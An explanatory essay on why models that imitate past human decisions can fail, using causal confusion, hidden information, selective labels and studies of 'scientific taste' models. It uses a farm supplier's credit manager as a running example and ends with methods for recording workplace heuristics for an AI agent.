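A model trained to imitate an expert can match the expert's decisions by relying on something that played no part in them. Researchers call this causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake. A model that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake when a pedestrian is in front of the car, and it drives well.

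The cue doesn't have to be a result of the action. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until somebody moves the bowl.

Testing on held-back records doesn't reveal the problem and may give the worse model the better score. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving experiment in a realistic video game, which compared a model that could see where the car had recently been with one that couldn't. The model with this history predicted held-back driving better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But when the models drove, it went little more than half as far as the other and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4.

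Something similar could easily happen at the supplier. Suppose a clerk sets a September reminder on the account whenever the manager decides to wait for a farmer. Almost every yes in the old files would then have a reminder, and a model trained on those files would match her decisions nearly perfectly by using the reminder to predict them. But it would refuse every new request, because the clerk sets the reminder only after the manager has decided.

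Anyone who knows the office would delete that field, but other misleading cues are harder to spot. De Haan and colleagues train a model that can work from different subsets of the inputs, find cases where the subsets give different answers, and ask the expert about those. The manager would give the same answer for a file with or without the reminder. If no expert is available, the learner can try acting on each subset and see which gets the best results. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses recordings of where the human was looking.

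None of this has solved the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews cases ranging from cars that stay stopped because they are already stopped to robots that ignore spoken instructions, and finds that each has needed its own fix. The one general remedy is to keep asking the expert, as DAgger does, which takes a lot of the expert's time. Learning from comparisons doesn't avoid the problem either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes three robot tasks in which a reward learned from people's preferences relied on the wrong features even after many comparisons.

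### When the reason came by telephone

A fact that affected the decision but isn't in the data is harder to deal with than a misleading field, which can at least be deleted. Suppose 200 of the supplier's customers are late this June and their files look alike. Half have a good reason, which the manager knows only because they told her by phone.

| | Farmers | Share who default if given credit | Manager gives credit to | Defaults among those |
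|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reason | 100 | 5% | 90 | 4.5 |
| No good reason | 100 | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| All | 200 | 22.5% | 100 | 8.5 |

The manager isn't perfect, but she does well: 8.5 per cent of the farmers she gives credit to default.

A model trained by behaviour cloning on these files learns how often she says yes, but not which farmers she says it to. She said yes to half of them, so the model gives every farmer a 50 per cent chance of credit. If it grants credit at that rate, it will choose about 50 farmers from each group. On average, 2.5 farmers with a good reason and 20 without one will default, which is 22.5 per cent of those chosen.

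A bigger model or more years of the same files wouldn't help. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) studies learners whose teacher can see more than they can, and gives a ceiling on how often a learner that always picks the likeliest action can agree with the teacher:

highest possible agreement = average, over situations, of the probability of the teacher's likeliest action

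On the supplier's files this is 50 per cent, but it would be 90 per cent if they included the reason. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a matching result for language models, in which the loss training can't remove equals the information the hidden fact carries about the teacher's action. Here that is 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

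### Working out the hidden fact

Sometimes a learner can infer the hidden fact from what happens later. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested this with a game in which one of five levers is correct. The expert knows which, while the learner gets only unreliable feedback after each pull. In some versions of the game, the cloned learner chose a lever at random and kept pulling it for 2,000 turns, so it was right only a fifth of the time. It treated its own earlier guesses as good evidence about the correct lever, as the expert's earlier pulls had been in the demonstrations.

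A credit model could make the same mistake. If it gave Pryce diesel on credit in June by chance, Pryce's record would show recent credit in July, and in the manager's records, customers with recent credit were mostly people she trusted. Swamy and colleagues proved that a learner can avoid this mistake if it makes its own decisions during training, and can eventually do about as well as the expert. Their proof assumes that events eventually reveal the hidden fact and that early mistakes do no lasting harm. Pryce's unpaid bill in September does reveal it, but by then the supplier has lost the money.

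Other methods work from fixed records but need to know more about how those records came about. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish facts that only the expert saw from disturbances that nobody saw. In their example, airline staff set profit margins knowing about seasonal events that the data leave out, while fuel and other operating costs, which they don't know at the time, also move the ticket price. The best a copier can do about the expert's private knowledge is to take her average action given everything on record:

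best copy(history) = E[expert's action | history]

Even this average is hard to learn, because the disturbances distort the recorded actions. Shao and colleagues can recover it if the disturbances simply add to the action and their effects die away within a known number of steps. Without such assumptions, recovering it is generally impossible. In any case, the average action for the June files is the 50 per cent answer that the copier already gives.

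Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, used simulated robots to test copying from an expert that had information the copier lacked. In one task, an ant-like robot crosses a maze in a hidden wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the copier has only a compass that the wind disturbs. Once the wind changed, four ordinary methods had a success rate of zero in both sizes of maze. The best causal method, which ignored the compass, succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts at the large maze, against the expert's 56 per cent. On a harder task with a humanoid robot, the best causal method succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts, against the expert's 34 per cent.

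The ordinary methods did just as well as the causal ones when the wind blew as it had during the demonstrations, so tests under familiar conditions did not reveal the problem. The causal methods also needed the researchers to supply a diagram of what influences what. Such a diagram is fairly easy to draw for a simulated ant, but drawing one for the credit office would require already knowing that telephone calls matter.

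### Outcomes that nobody sees

The supplier could ignore the manager's judgement and train a model on who actually paid. Training on outcomes worked well for Meehl's formulas, but the supplier knows who paid only among the farmers who got credit. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. It uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him.

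In the June records, 8.5 per cent of the farmers with credit defaulted. All the files look alike, so a model trained on these outcomes predicts 8.5 per cent for every late payer. The true default rate for all 200 is 22.5 per cent. If the supplier believed the model and gave everyone credit, it would expect 17 defaults and get 45. The better the manager is at using what she hears on the telephone, the safer late payers look in her records.

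*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a problem D'Amour encountered as a student while advising a company that made very small loans. He could check the model's decisions when it was stricter than the loan officers, because the company knew whether those borrowers had repaid. When the model was more lenient, the officers had made no loan, so there was no repayment record to check it against. The same gap affects models trained on other institutions' decisions, as well as field studies that compare models with the people they might replace.

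Without further assumptions, the supplier can only work out a range for the overall default rate. Of the 100 farmers with credit, 8.5 defaulted, and the supplier doesn't know how many of the other 100 would have. The overall rate is 4.25 per cent (8.5 out of 200) if all of those would have paid, and 54.25 per cent (108.5 out of 200) if none would have.

D'Amour explains how a randomised trial can help, using a method developed by Ben-Michael and colleagues. If a lender randomly assigns cases to staff who work either with or without a model's advice, it can measure exactly how much the advice changes the quality of their decisions. For a model acting alone, the trial still gives only a range, though a narrower one. The method also assumes that the outcome depends on the decision and not on who made it. That may be wrong for farm credit, since Dunn might feel more obliged to repay a loan if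 a manager trusted him with it than if a program approved it.

When several people make the decisions, the more lenient ones approve some cases that stricter colleagues would have rejected, so researchers can see how those cases turn out. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method uses these differences, so it can't help with the supplier, which has only one manager. Credit scorers sometimes fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), for example, a simple model labels the rejected applicants for whom its predictions are most confident, and the method deliberately adds more predicted defaulters than payers. Such predictions can't distinguish Dunn from Pryce if their files are the same.

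### Recording the reason

Both problems largely disappear if the manager records which farmers had a good reason and the model has this information when it decides. A model that copies the manager then learns to give credit to 90 per cent of the farmers with a reason and 10 per cent of the rest, and its default rate falls from 22.5 per cent to 8.5 per cent, the same as the manager's. A model trained on outcomes predicts that 5 per cent of farmers with a reason will default and 40 per cent of the rest, which averages to the correct 22.5 per cent over all 200. It could have a lower default rate than the manager by giving credit only to farmers with a reason.

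The copier's improvement follows from the arithmetic, but the outcome model's depends on two conditions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states formally. First, among farmers with the same record, the manager's choice must be unrelated to who would repay. If she picked her 10 exceptions because they sounded reliable, they would be better risks than the 90 she refused, and their 40 per cent default rate would be too low for the whole group. Second, she must give credit to some farmers of every kind. If she always refused those without a reason, the model's predictions for them would have to be based on the others, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that such predictions may be wrong. Even 10 exceptions give a very imprecise estimate, because four defaults out of 10 are compatible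 with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

The supplier could instead give credit to a random sample of the farmers the manager would refuse. Of the 100 she would refuse, 10 have a good reason and 90 don't, so 36.5 per cent would default. Averaging that with the 8.5 per cent among the farmers she accepts gives 22.5 per cent, and nobody needs to know the reasons. This is the most reliable way to find the overall rate, but three or four of every 10 refused farmers given credit would default, and the supplier still couldn't tell which farmers were risky. *Hidden Tails* (2026) offers a way to choose which missing outcomes are most worth paying for when the concern is large but rare losses.

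Another approach, which *RAIL* (2026) uses for robots, is to train the teacher only on information the learner also has. The learner can then copy the teacher exactly. But a credit manager who had to ignore her telephone calls would do no better than the copier, and 22.5 per cent of a perfect copy's farmers would still default. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, takes a test from robotics: private knowledge does less harm when the learner can reconstruct it from what it sees when it is in use. For example, if farmers who ring early also tend to send part of the money, the ledger might contain enough information to infer who rang early.

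It might be better for the model to find out the reason itself, but copying decisions won't teach it to do so. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) examines a similar case, in which a teacher answers questions about a picture already zoomed in on the right part, while the learner starts from the whole picture. Copying the teacher's answers doesn't show the learner how to zoom in, and in practice it tends to make the learner zoom in less. The supplier's files likewise record a yes for Dunn and a no for Pryce, but not the conversations that came first. To learn to ring a farmer before deciding, a model would need records of the manager's calls or a reward that makes calling worthwhile.

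## Can models learn to judge from records of past decisions?

Academic publishing leaves a much larger record of decisions than the farm supplier, which has one credit manager and a few hundred customers. Editors and referees have been choosing among research papers for decades, and anyone can look up which journal published a paper and how often other researchers cited it. Several teams have used this record to teach models "scientific taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. The models became good at predicting the record, in one field better than a panel of journal editors, but whether that counts as good judgement depends on what the record measures.

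### Learning from where papers appeared

Individual reviewers barely agree about a paper's quality, yet over the years their combined decisions produce a fairly stable ranking of journals. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that the publication record therefore holds what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which no single reviewer could state.

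The test covered eight social sciences. In each field, experts sorted the journals into four tiers, called exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model then condensed each paper into a pitch of 120 to 150 words. The pitch gave the research question, the theory behind it and the claimed contribution, but left out the results, the journal and the authors' names. One pitch was for a study of whether employers think less of job applicants who list video gaming on their CV than of those who list volleyball.

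Each training example paired a pitch with one word for the tier of the journal that published the paper. The model gives each of the four possible words a probability, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct one, using the same log-loss as behaviour cloning. Here the model learns from the decisions of a whole field instead of a manager's. The examples include no reasons for where a paper was published, and the model never writes any. Gong and colleagues used between 2,094 and 5,593 examples per field and three small models. Training all the models took about $80 in fees and 72 hours on one data-centre chip.

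The test papers all appeared after June 2025, and none were in the training data. The test set had the same number of papers from each tier, so random guessing would get 25 per cent right.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
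| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Choosing the best of several models after seeing their test scores slightly inflates the results. But all three models beat their untrained versions in every field, by 35 percentage points on average.

### How editors did on the same task

Management was the only field in which Gong and colleagues also tested people. They recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches. On average, an editor got 36.2 per cent right. The editors' vote was tied on 31 of the 120 pitches. On the rest, the majority vote was right 41.6 per cent of the time. A vote among 174 junior researchers did about as well. Eleven leading general models averaged 31.1 per cent, even with a prompt that spelled out what experts look for. Many rated pitches too highly,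 and six never placed a pitch in the lowest tier.

The gap between the fine-tuned models and the rest was much smaller when Gong and colleagues asked several models to pick the better of two pitches, where guessing would be right half the time. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.0 per cent for the same model without fine-tuning and 78.7 per cent for GPT-5.2. The general models could therefore already tell better pitches from worse ones fairly well, and mostly lacked information about where the field draws the lines between tiers.

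The same may be true of the editors. Their agreement on exact tiers was barely above chance, but they agreed moderately well on which pitches were better. An editor who ranks every pitch correctly but has a stricter idea of "strong" will get many tiers wrong. Human scores on the two-pitch task would have been a fairer comparison, but Gong and colleagues report none.

Editors also normally read a whole manuscript, including its methods and results, along with the referees' opinions of it. Here they had one paragraph and typically spent about two minutes on it. Each pitch got only about three votes. The models had trained on thousands of pitches in the same format, with the answers. Gong and colleagues argue that the missing information affects all the models equally, so comparisons among the models are still fair. That argument doesn't extend to the editors, because part of their skill probably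 lies in using the information that the pitches leave out.

The editors and the models made different mistakes. On the 89 pitches without a tied vote, two fine-tuned models combined were right about 32 that the editors got wrong, and wrong about 13 that the editors got right. Nobody has a rule for knowing which to believe on a given pitch, but someone who always chose correctly would have been right 77.5 per cent of the time.

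### Knowing when it is guessing

The probability that a model gives to its chosen tier can serve as a measure of its confidence. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so training should make the model well calibrated, meaning that this probability is close to its real chance of being right.

All the fine-tuned models were more confident on average when they were right than when they were wrong. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, their accuracy averaged 94.6 per cent across the fields, although in management a tenth is only 12 pitches. The confidence of GPT-4.1-nano, the best calibrated of the three models, differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.5 without fine-tuning, the difference was about 63 points, because it was nearly certain of answers that were mostly wrong. The editors' confidence didn't reliably predict whether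 they were right, and neither did their seniority or their familiarity with the topic.

Gong and colleagues therefore suggest using such models for triage, where the model handles the cases it predicts with high confidence and people handle the rest. This could work well for the supplier. Given identical files for Dunn and Pryce, a calibrated model would estimate each one's chance of getting credit at 50 per cent. The supplier could send any case near 50 per cent to the manager, who knows about the phone calls.

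When all four management models agreed on a pitch, they were right 36 times out of 51, or 71 per cent. Fourteen of those pitches were for papers from exceptional journals, and the models were right about all 14. But someone using the models doesn't yet know which tier a paper belongs to, so the 71 per cent is a better guide to how far to trust their agreement.

### Does writing out the reasons help?

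Reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics by rewarding them for written reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Gong and colleagues tried this with the management papers. The model wrote its reasoning and then named a tier. It earned 1 point for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, but nothing if the tier was further off or if its reasoning pointed to a different tier from its answer. It scored 40.3 per cent, which beat the average general model but fell well short of the 55.0 to 59.2 per cent that direct fine-tuning achieved. Extended reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5 either, which scored 31.2 per cent with it and 32.3 per cent without it.

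Gong and colleagues think this kind of judgement is hard to break into steps, so a model learns it better from examples than from reasoning in words. They cite research in which people made worse choices after analysing their reasons.

The reward scheme is another possible explanation. With equal numbers of pitches in each tier, a model that always answered "strong" would earn 0.4 points per pitch, while one that always answered "exceptional" would earn 0.325. An uncertain model therefore earns more by choosing a middle tier, but the test gave credit only for exact answers. Gong and colleagues also started from different versions of the models for this experiment and tried only one reward scheme.

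Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of journal tiers and found that reinforcement learning with written reasoning worked well. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same narrow subject and a similar date, but one had clearly more citations. More than four-fifths of the pairs were in physics. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing, and earned 1 point if it picked the paper with more citations.

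Tong and colleagues tested every pair of papers in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times, so that it couldn't score well by favouring whichever paper came first. Training raised their best model's score from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. GPT-5.4, a general model, scored 81.6 per cent without that training.

So written reasoning doesn't always make this kind of judgement worse. Tong and colleagues had over a hundred times as many examples as Gong and colleagues had in any one field. Their model also only had to choose between two papers, so it had no tier boundaries to learn. Either difference could explain why Tong and colleagues got better results.

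### What the models may have picked up on

Journal tiers differ in subject as well as prestige. In psychology, the fair tier includes specialist journals on ageing, happiness and the psychology of women, and the limited tier includes journals on religion, infancy and people's relationship with nature. A model that learned to answer "limited" whenever a pitch mentioned religion would often be right without judging the idea. Psychology is also the highest-scoring field.

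The results in economics fit this explanation too. The lower two tiers include journals of agricultural economics, health economics, economic history and post-Soviet affairs. The best model found 74 per cent of the fair papers and 80 per cent of the limited ones, and was rarely wrong when it used those labels. It found only 46 per cent of the exceptional papers. The five exceptional journals publish on many of the same subjects as the strong ones, so a paper's subject helps much less to tell those two tiers apart.

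Gong and colleagues answer that general models scored close to chance without fine-tuning, although their training data probably included a good deal about journal rankings. They argue that these models should have done better if surface cues were enough. But the general models hadn't learned which subjects go with which tier, and fine-tuning could teach them that. When Gong and colleagues tried a prompt that listed leading journals, the general models did start matching pitches to journals by topic and style, so the researchers left this prompt out of their main comparison. The prompt didn't bring the general models close to the fine-tuned ones, so topic may explain only part of the difference, or models may need fine-tuning to use topic well.

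They also flagged journals that didn't belong, such as two tourism journals that a database lists under sociology. The paper describes checks that set these journals aside but gives no scores for them.

In another check, each pitch was cut to between 40 and 60 words, which removed much of the theory and the claims about the paper's contribution. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent, so it wasn't relying mainly on how the authors described their contribution. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano probably was, because its score fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent. Neither result is strong evidence about whether the models relied on topic, since even a short pitch reveals it.

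Little of what the models learned in management applied elsewhere. On the other seven fields, the management-trained GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9 per cent and the three smaller models about 33 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for the best models trained in those fields. This may be because each discipline has its own taste or just because its journals cover their own subjects, but the test doesn't show which.

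The learning held up better over time. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 judged 46.7 per cent of recent papers correctly, against 58.3 per cent for the same model trained on newer papers. The version trained on older papers rated about 50 per cent too many papers as exceptional. Gong and colleagues suggest that the top journals have become harder to get into as submissions have grown, while the signs of a good idea have changed less.

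Tong and colleagues controlled for topic more directly. One test used 541 pairs linked to the same academic, in the same narrow subject and the same three months. Another used 245 pairs with very similar titles and abstracts. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the author's reputation and the broad topic can't explain everything the model learned.

Their model also did well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. A version trained only on computer science improved in physics and mathematics too. The main model correctly predicted which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher 88.5 per cent of the time, up from 76.8 per cent before training. These pairs were fairly easy, since the scores typically differed by about six points on a ten-point scale. But the model had never trained on review scores, so it must have learned something that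 citations and reviews have in common.

That common element could still be what researchers currently find attractive. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model picks a paper on a training algorithm over one on producing training data, because algorithms stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm works.

### From judging ideas to proposing them

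Once a model can compare ideas, its verdicts can serve as the reward for training another model to propose them. Tong and colleagues gave the second model a recent paper and had it write eight follow-up ideas, each in the form of a title and abstract. The judge then compared every idea with every other:

reward for an idea = comparisons it won / 7

Three strong general models compared the model's ideas from before and after reinforcement learning with this reward, and preferred the later ideas 81.5 per cent of the time.

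Much of this improvement didn't depend on learning from citations. When Tong and colleagues used an ordinary model with no citation training as the judge, the resulting ideas still beat the original model's 73.0 per cent of the time. Using the citation-trained judge added 8.5 points.

It is also unclear whether the ideas were any good, because nobody tried them out. Three models compared them by predicting which would get more citations. The models' majority vote had been correct for 84.4 per cent of pairs of real papers, but those papers reported finished work, while a proposal's abstract can promise results that the research might not produce. In TasteVal, by contrast, a poor choice of experiment led to a poor result.

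### One scientist's taste

A model of a whole field's taste is like a model of how credit managers in general decide, but the supplier wants to copy one particular manager from far fewer decisions. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on a similar problem for researchers in quantum algorithms by separating a proposal's qualities from how much a given person cares about them.

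Their system first scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same whoever is choosing. A set of weights represents how much the field values each criterion, and a second set represents how one researcher departs from the field:

preference for A over B = sum, over the criteria, of (field weight + personal weight) × (A's score − B's score) + adjustments from rules

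The system predicts that the researcher will choose A if the total is positive. Suppose A scores 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, B scores 1 for novelty and 3 for generality, and they are equal on everything else. A is then 2 points ahead on novelty and 2 behind on generality. If the field's weights are 0.5 for novelty and 0.6 for generality, the total is 1.0 − 1.2, or −0.2, and the field prefers B. If a researcher's personal weight adds 0.3 to novelty, the total becomes 1.6 − 1.2, or 0.4, and that researcher prefers A.

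The rules cover preferences that depend on circumstances, which fixed weights can't express. The system keeps a personal rule only if it helps to predict choices that weren't used to fit it and doesn't make correct predictions wrong.

The system uses hindsight when learning to score proposals and to weigh the criteria as the field does. A "student" model judges a proposal using only information available at the time. A "teacher" model, which can also see the finished work, later papers and citations, examines the student's mistakes and rewrites its instructions without changing its weights. If the student accepted an empty claim of novelty, for example, the teacher might add an instruction to require evidence for such claims. A separate check rejects any instruction that reveals what happened later, and the system keeps a change only if it improves judgements of other proposals.

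The credit manager could teach a clerk in a similar way. In October, when she knows who paid, she could go back over the clerk's June decisions and tell him what he should have noticed in the files. This would help only if the files contained some sign of who would pay.

Seven researchers each chose between two proposals 25 times, 15 for the system to learn from and 10 to test it. Fan and colleagues gave more weight to choices the researchers were confident about, and counted a prediction as correct only if it was right with the proposals in both orders. Their full method scored 0.693 out of 1, against 0.642 for the best alternative. But the field-level part alone scored 0.680, so learning each person's taste added only 0.013, equivalent to about one of the 70 test choices. That small gain came from the rules, since personal weights alone didn't help.

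The researchers' tastes differed. Two of them made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, and the full method predicted more of these conflicting choices than personal weights alone did. But 15 choices seem too few to learn much about one person. The "field" in this experiment is also a questionable stand-in for physicists, because its preferences came from a panel of language models that had seen how the research turned out.

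A live trial with 20 researchers from several disciplines compared the personalised system with a general model that had each user's history in its prompt. When the two ranked proposals differently and the user showed more interest in one, by opening, refining or adopting it, that proposal was the personalised system's choice 68 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the system found proposals people liked, but not that the proposals would have led to good research.

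### Past selection is not proof of quality

These scores all measure agreement with what people chose or came to admire. In the management test, an editor's verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the tier of the journal that had published the paper. If a top journal had published a weak idea, a model that had learned what the journal tends to publish would score better than an editor who spotted the weakness. The test can show that the models predict journals' choices from a short pitch better than editors do, but not that they are better at recognising good ideas.

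Gong and colleagues accept that a journal's tier is only a proxy for merit. A strong idea may end up in a minor journal because the authors carried it out badly, and a modest one may reach a top journal through excellent methods and writing. Even a perfect judge of ideas would therefore disagree with the record fairly often. They also warn that their models may inherit known biases in favour of incremental work and established approaches. Calibration doesn't correct these biases. If journals consistently undervalue a kind of research, a model can learn to predict its rejection accurately and with justified confidence, just as a model that copied the credit office's decisions would reliably turn down tenant farmers.

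The record also contains only ideas that were published somewhere, so the models never saw those that every journal rejected or nobody pursued. Similarly, the supplier doesn't know whether the farmers it refused credit would have paid, but it does learn which of the others paid. A journal's decision to publish a paper doesn't show whether the paper's idea was right.

Citations involve more people and allow more time for a paper's value to emerge. But Gong and colleagues point out that citation counts also depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't remove every bias, and that some important papers go almost unnoticed for years.

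A more convincing test would compare a model's judgements with something other than the field's opinion. Gong and colleagues mention BrainGPT, a model further trained on neuroscience papers, which predicted experimental results better than neuroscientists did. Experimental results can contradict everybody's expectations, which a journal's tier only reflects. In the social sciences, researchers could check whether the ideas a model rates highly lead to findings that other teams can reproduce. Neither the journal-tier study nor the citation study included such a test.

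Using these models for triage could also make later records less informative. If a model quickly rejected papers that looked like past failures, people would have fewer chances to discover that some of those rejections were wrong. Gong and colleagues say that models will need retraining as standards change, but the newer records would partly reflect the older model's output.

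## How can one workplace's heuristics be captured and given to an AI system?

The credit manager will retire in a few years, and the supplier wants an AI agent to handle credit requests when she does. The agent can't learn enough from her old files, because they leave out what she heard on the telephone. The supplier therefore has to keep better records, work out what they mean and put the result in a form an agent can use. It must then test the agent and keep its instructions up to date.

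### Recording the work

The cheapest record is a decision log. Whenever the manager makes or refuses an exception to the 60-day rule, she writes a few lines straight away, before she knows who will pay. Her entries for June might look like this:

| | Dunn | Pryce |
|---|---|---|
| In the file | 70 days late, wheat, harvest in eight weeks | The same |
| Not in the file | Rang before the due date; driver thinks the crop looks well | Rang after the second reminder |
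| Decision | Diesel on credit until 30 September | Refused |
| Reason | Money comes with the harvest, and he warned us | Something about how he talked of the autumn |
| What would change it | Hail, or grain already promised to another creditor | Not sure |
| Check in October | Did he pay? | Old invoice only, since he got no diesel |

The second row takes her a minute and is probably more useful than the rest. The vague reason for refusing Pryce is also worth keeping, because if similar remarks appear beside a dozen other names, someone can ask her what those farmers had in common.

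A manager's edits are also useful. When she changes a refusal letter that a model drafted, the two versions show what she objected to without her having to explain it. But one edit can have several possible reasons. If she cuts a sentence about legal action, she may think it too harsh, or she may know that the supplier never sues anyone.

If staff agree to it, recording their screens captures work they wouldn't think to write down. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired 48 people to do 16 office tasks and recorded their screens, clicks and keystrokes. The average session contained about 5,800 actions, most of them single key presses and small scrolls. Merging these left about 980 actions per session, which is still far too many for anyone to read usefully.

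A model can also interview people. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tries to document a company's data tables by questioning its employees. After each answer, the agent updates its description, scores it out of 10, lists what is missing, and decides whether to continue with that employee or try someone else. If an employee mentions a colleague who may know more, the agent questions that colleague next. In 94.9 per cent of 864 simulations, the agent recovered all the information about a table, sometimes without reaching the one specialist who had all of it at the start.

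The employees in the simulations were also language models, and they knew a set of facts about columns in a table, which the researchers had put into words before the interviews began. The result shows that an agent can track down scattered facts among cooperative colleagues. The supplier seems to need this, because the driver knows about Dunn's crop and the manager knows about his phone call. But the result isn't evidence that an agent could find out what bothered the manager about Pryce.

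### Finding the steps in a recording

A raw recording contains events such as a click at a certain point on the screen. Wang and colleagues turned these into named steps by cutting the recording wherever the picture changed sharply, then having a language model join neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose. Changing a column's width, making the top row bold and adding borders became one step, "apply formatting to data sheet". The same model then judged that 93 per cent of the steps matched the actions grouped under them.

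People at work also switch between jobs, so the steps of one task are mixed up with those of others. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, tackle this problem. Their method has three stages:

1. A model compares the screenshots before and after each event to work out what the event did, and groups the events into activities.
2. It assigns each activity to a task, using clues such as file names and people's names that recur when the user returns to the same job.
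3. For each task, it builds one outline of the person's goals and another of the order of the steps, including any repetition, and reconciles the two.

To test the second stage, Jiang and colleagues cut up 38 of the sessions that Wang and colleagues had recorded and shuffled together pieces of up to 15 of them. The method sorted the pieces back into their tasks almost perfectly, scoring 0.974 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was less accurate at describing the steps. One judging model accepted 74.9 per cent of its descriptions and 30.3 per cent of the earlier method's, while another accepted 87.8 and 68.6 per cent respectively. Accuracy was lower in stretches where the person was correcting an error or searching for something, and nearly nine out of ten sessions contained such stretches.

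The method can represent sequential and repeated steps. It leaves out choices between alternatives, because a recording shows the option the person took and usually not the others. If the manager recorded a morning's work, the outline might read "for each late customer, open the account, check the balance, update the credit limit". Dunn and Pryce would both fit this outline, and her different treatment of them would appear as two different numbers typed into the same box.

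The procedure for giving Dunn credit is to open his account, lift the hold and set a new due date, which a temporary clerk could learn in ten minutes. Deciding whether to lift the hold takes judgement.

### Asking for the reason

Two companies already sell tools that turn recordings into skill files, which are written instructions that an agent loads when it needs to do a particular kind of task. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes a feature that records the user's screen, clicks, typing and voice for up to about ten minutes. Claude, Anthropic's model, then proposes a skill, which the user can read before saving or dismissing. Anthropic keeps some screenshots but not the video or audio. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* describes a similar feature for Codex, the company's agent, and suggests uses such as filing an expense claim or booking a parking space.

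Both companies recognise that a recording leaves out the user's reasons. Anthropic recommends talking while recording, because Claude can't tell from the screen why someone skips a step or how they choose between two options. OpenAI advises users to add "hidden preferences" and decision points afterwards. It also notes that the feature works best when the steps are stable and the criteria for success are clear, and credit exceptions meet neither condition very well.

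Narrating in this way is a form of thinking aloud. The manager might say "he rang early, so I'm not worried" as she lifts the hold on Dunn's account. Her comment puts the previously unrecorded telephone call on record. But it is only her own explanation of her decision, so the supplier should check it against which customers pay.

### Recording where a rule fails

A manager who talks through her work will mostly describe cases where her rules hold. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that organisations' manuals are similarly limited, because they describe the normal procedure, while experienced staff also remember when it failed. Li and Zhao propose recording those failures with a method they call O-I-B-A-R, for OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT.

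Suppose that some years ago the manager waited for a wheat grower called Marsh, who brought in a good harvest and still didn't pay, because he had promised the grain to his bank. The supplier could fill in the form like this:

- **OPEN** is a judgement that could turn out wrong, and where it applies. Wheat growers who are late in June should get credit until after harvest.
- **IS** is a condition under which it holds. The grower has no money in June because the farm's income arrives in the autumn.
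- **BUT** is a real case in which it failed. Marsh's income arrived in the autumn and went to the bank.
- **ACTION** is what the supplier does in the next case, after finding out who has first claim on the grain.
- **RESULT** is what happened, and whether it changes the rule.

The BUT entry must add something new. "It fails when the income doesn't arrive in the autumn" only reverses the IS entry. Comparing Marsh with growers who paid should reveal one fact that made the difference, which here is who gets the grain money. If several facts differ, Li and Zhao suggest splitting the incident into separate comparisons. They borrow the idea from Patrick Winston, who showed in 1970 that a program could learn a concept from "near misses", examples that fall just outside it.

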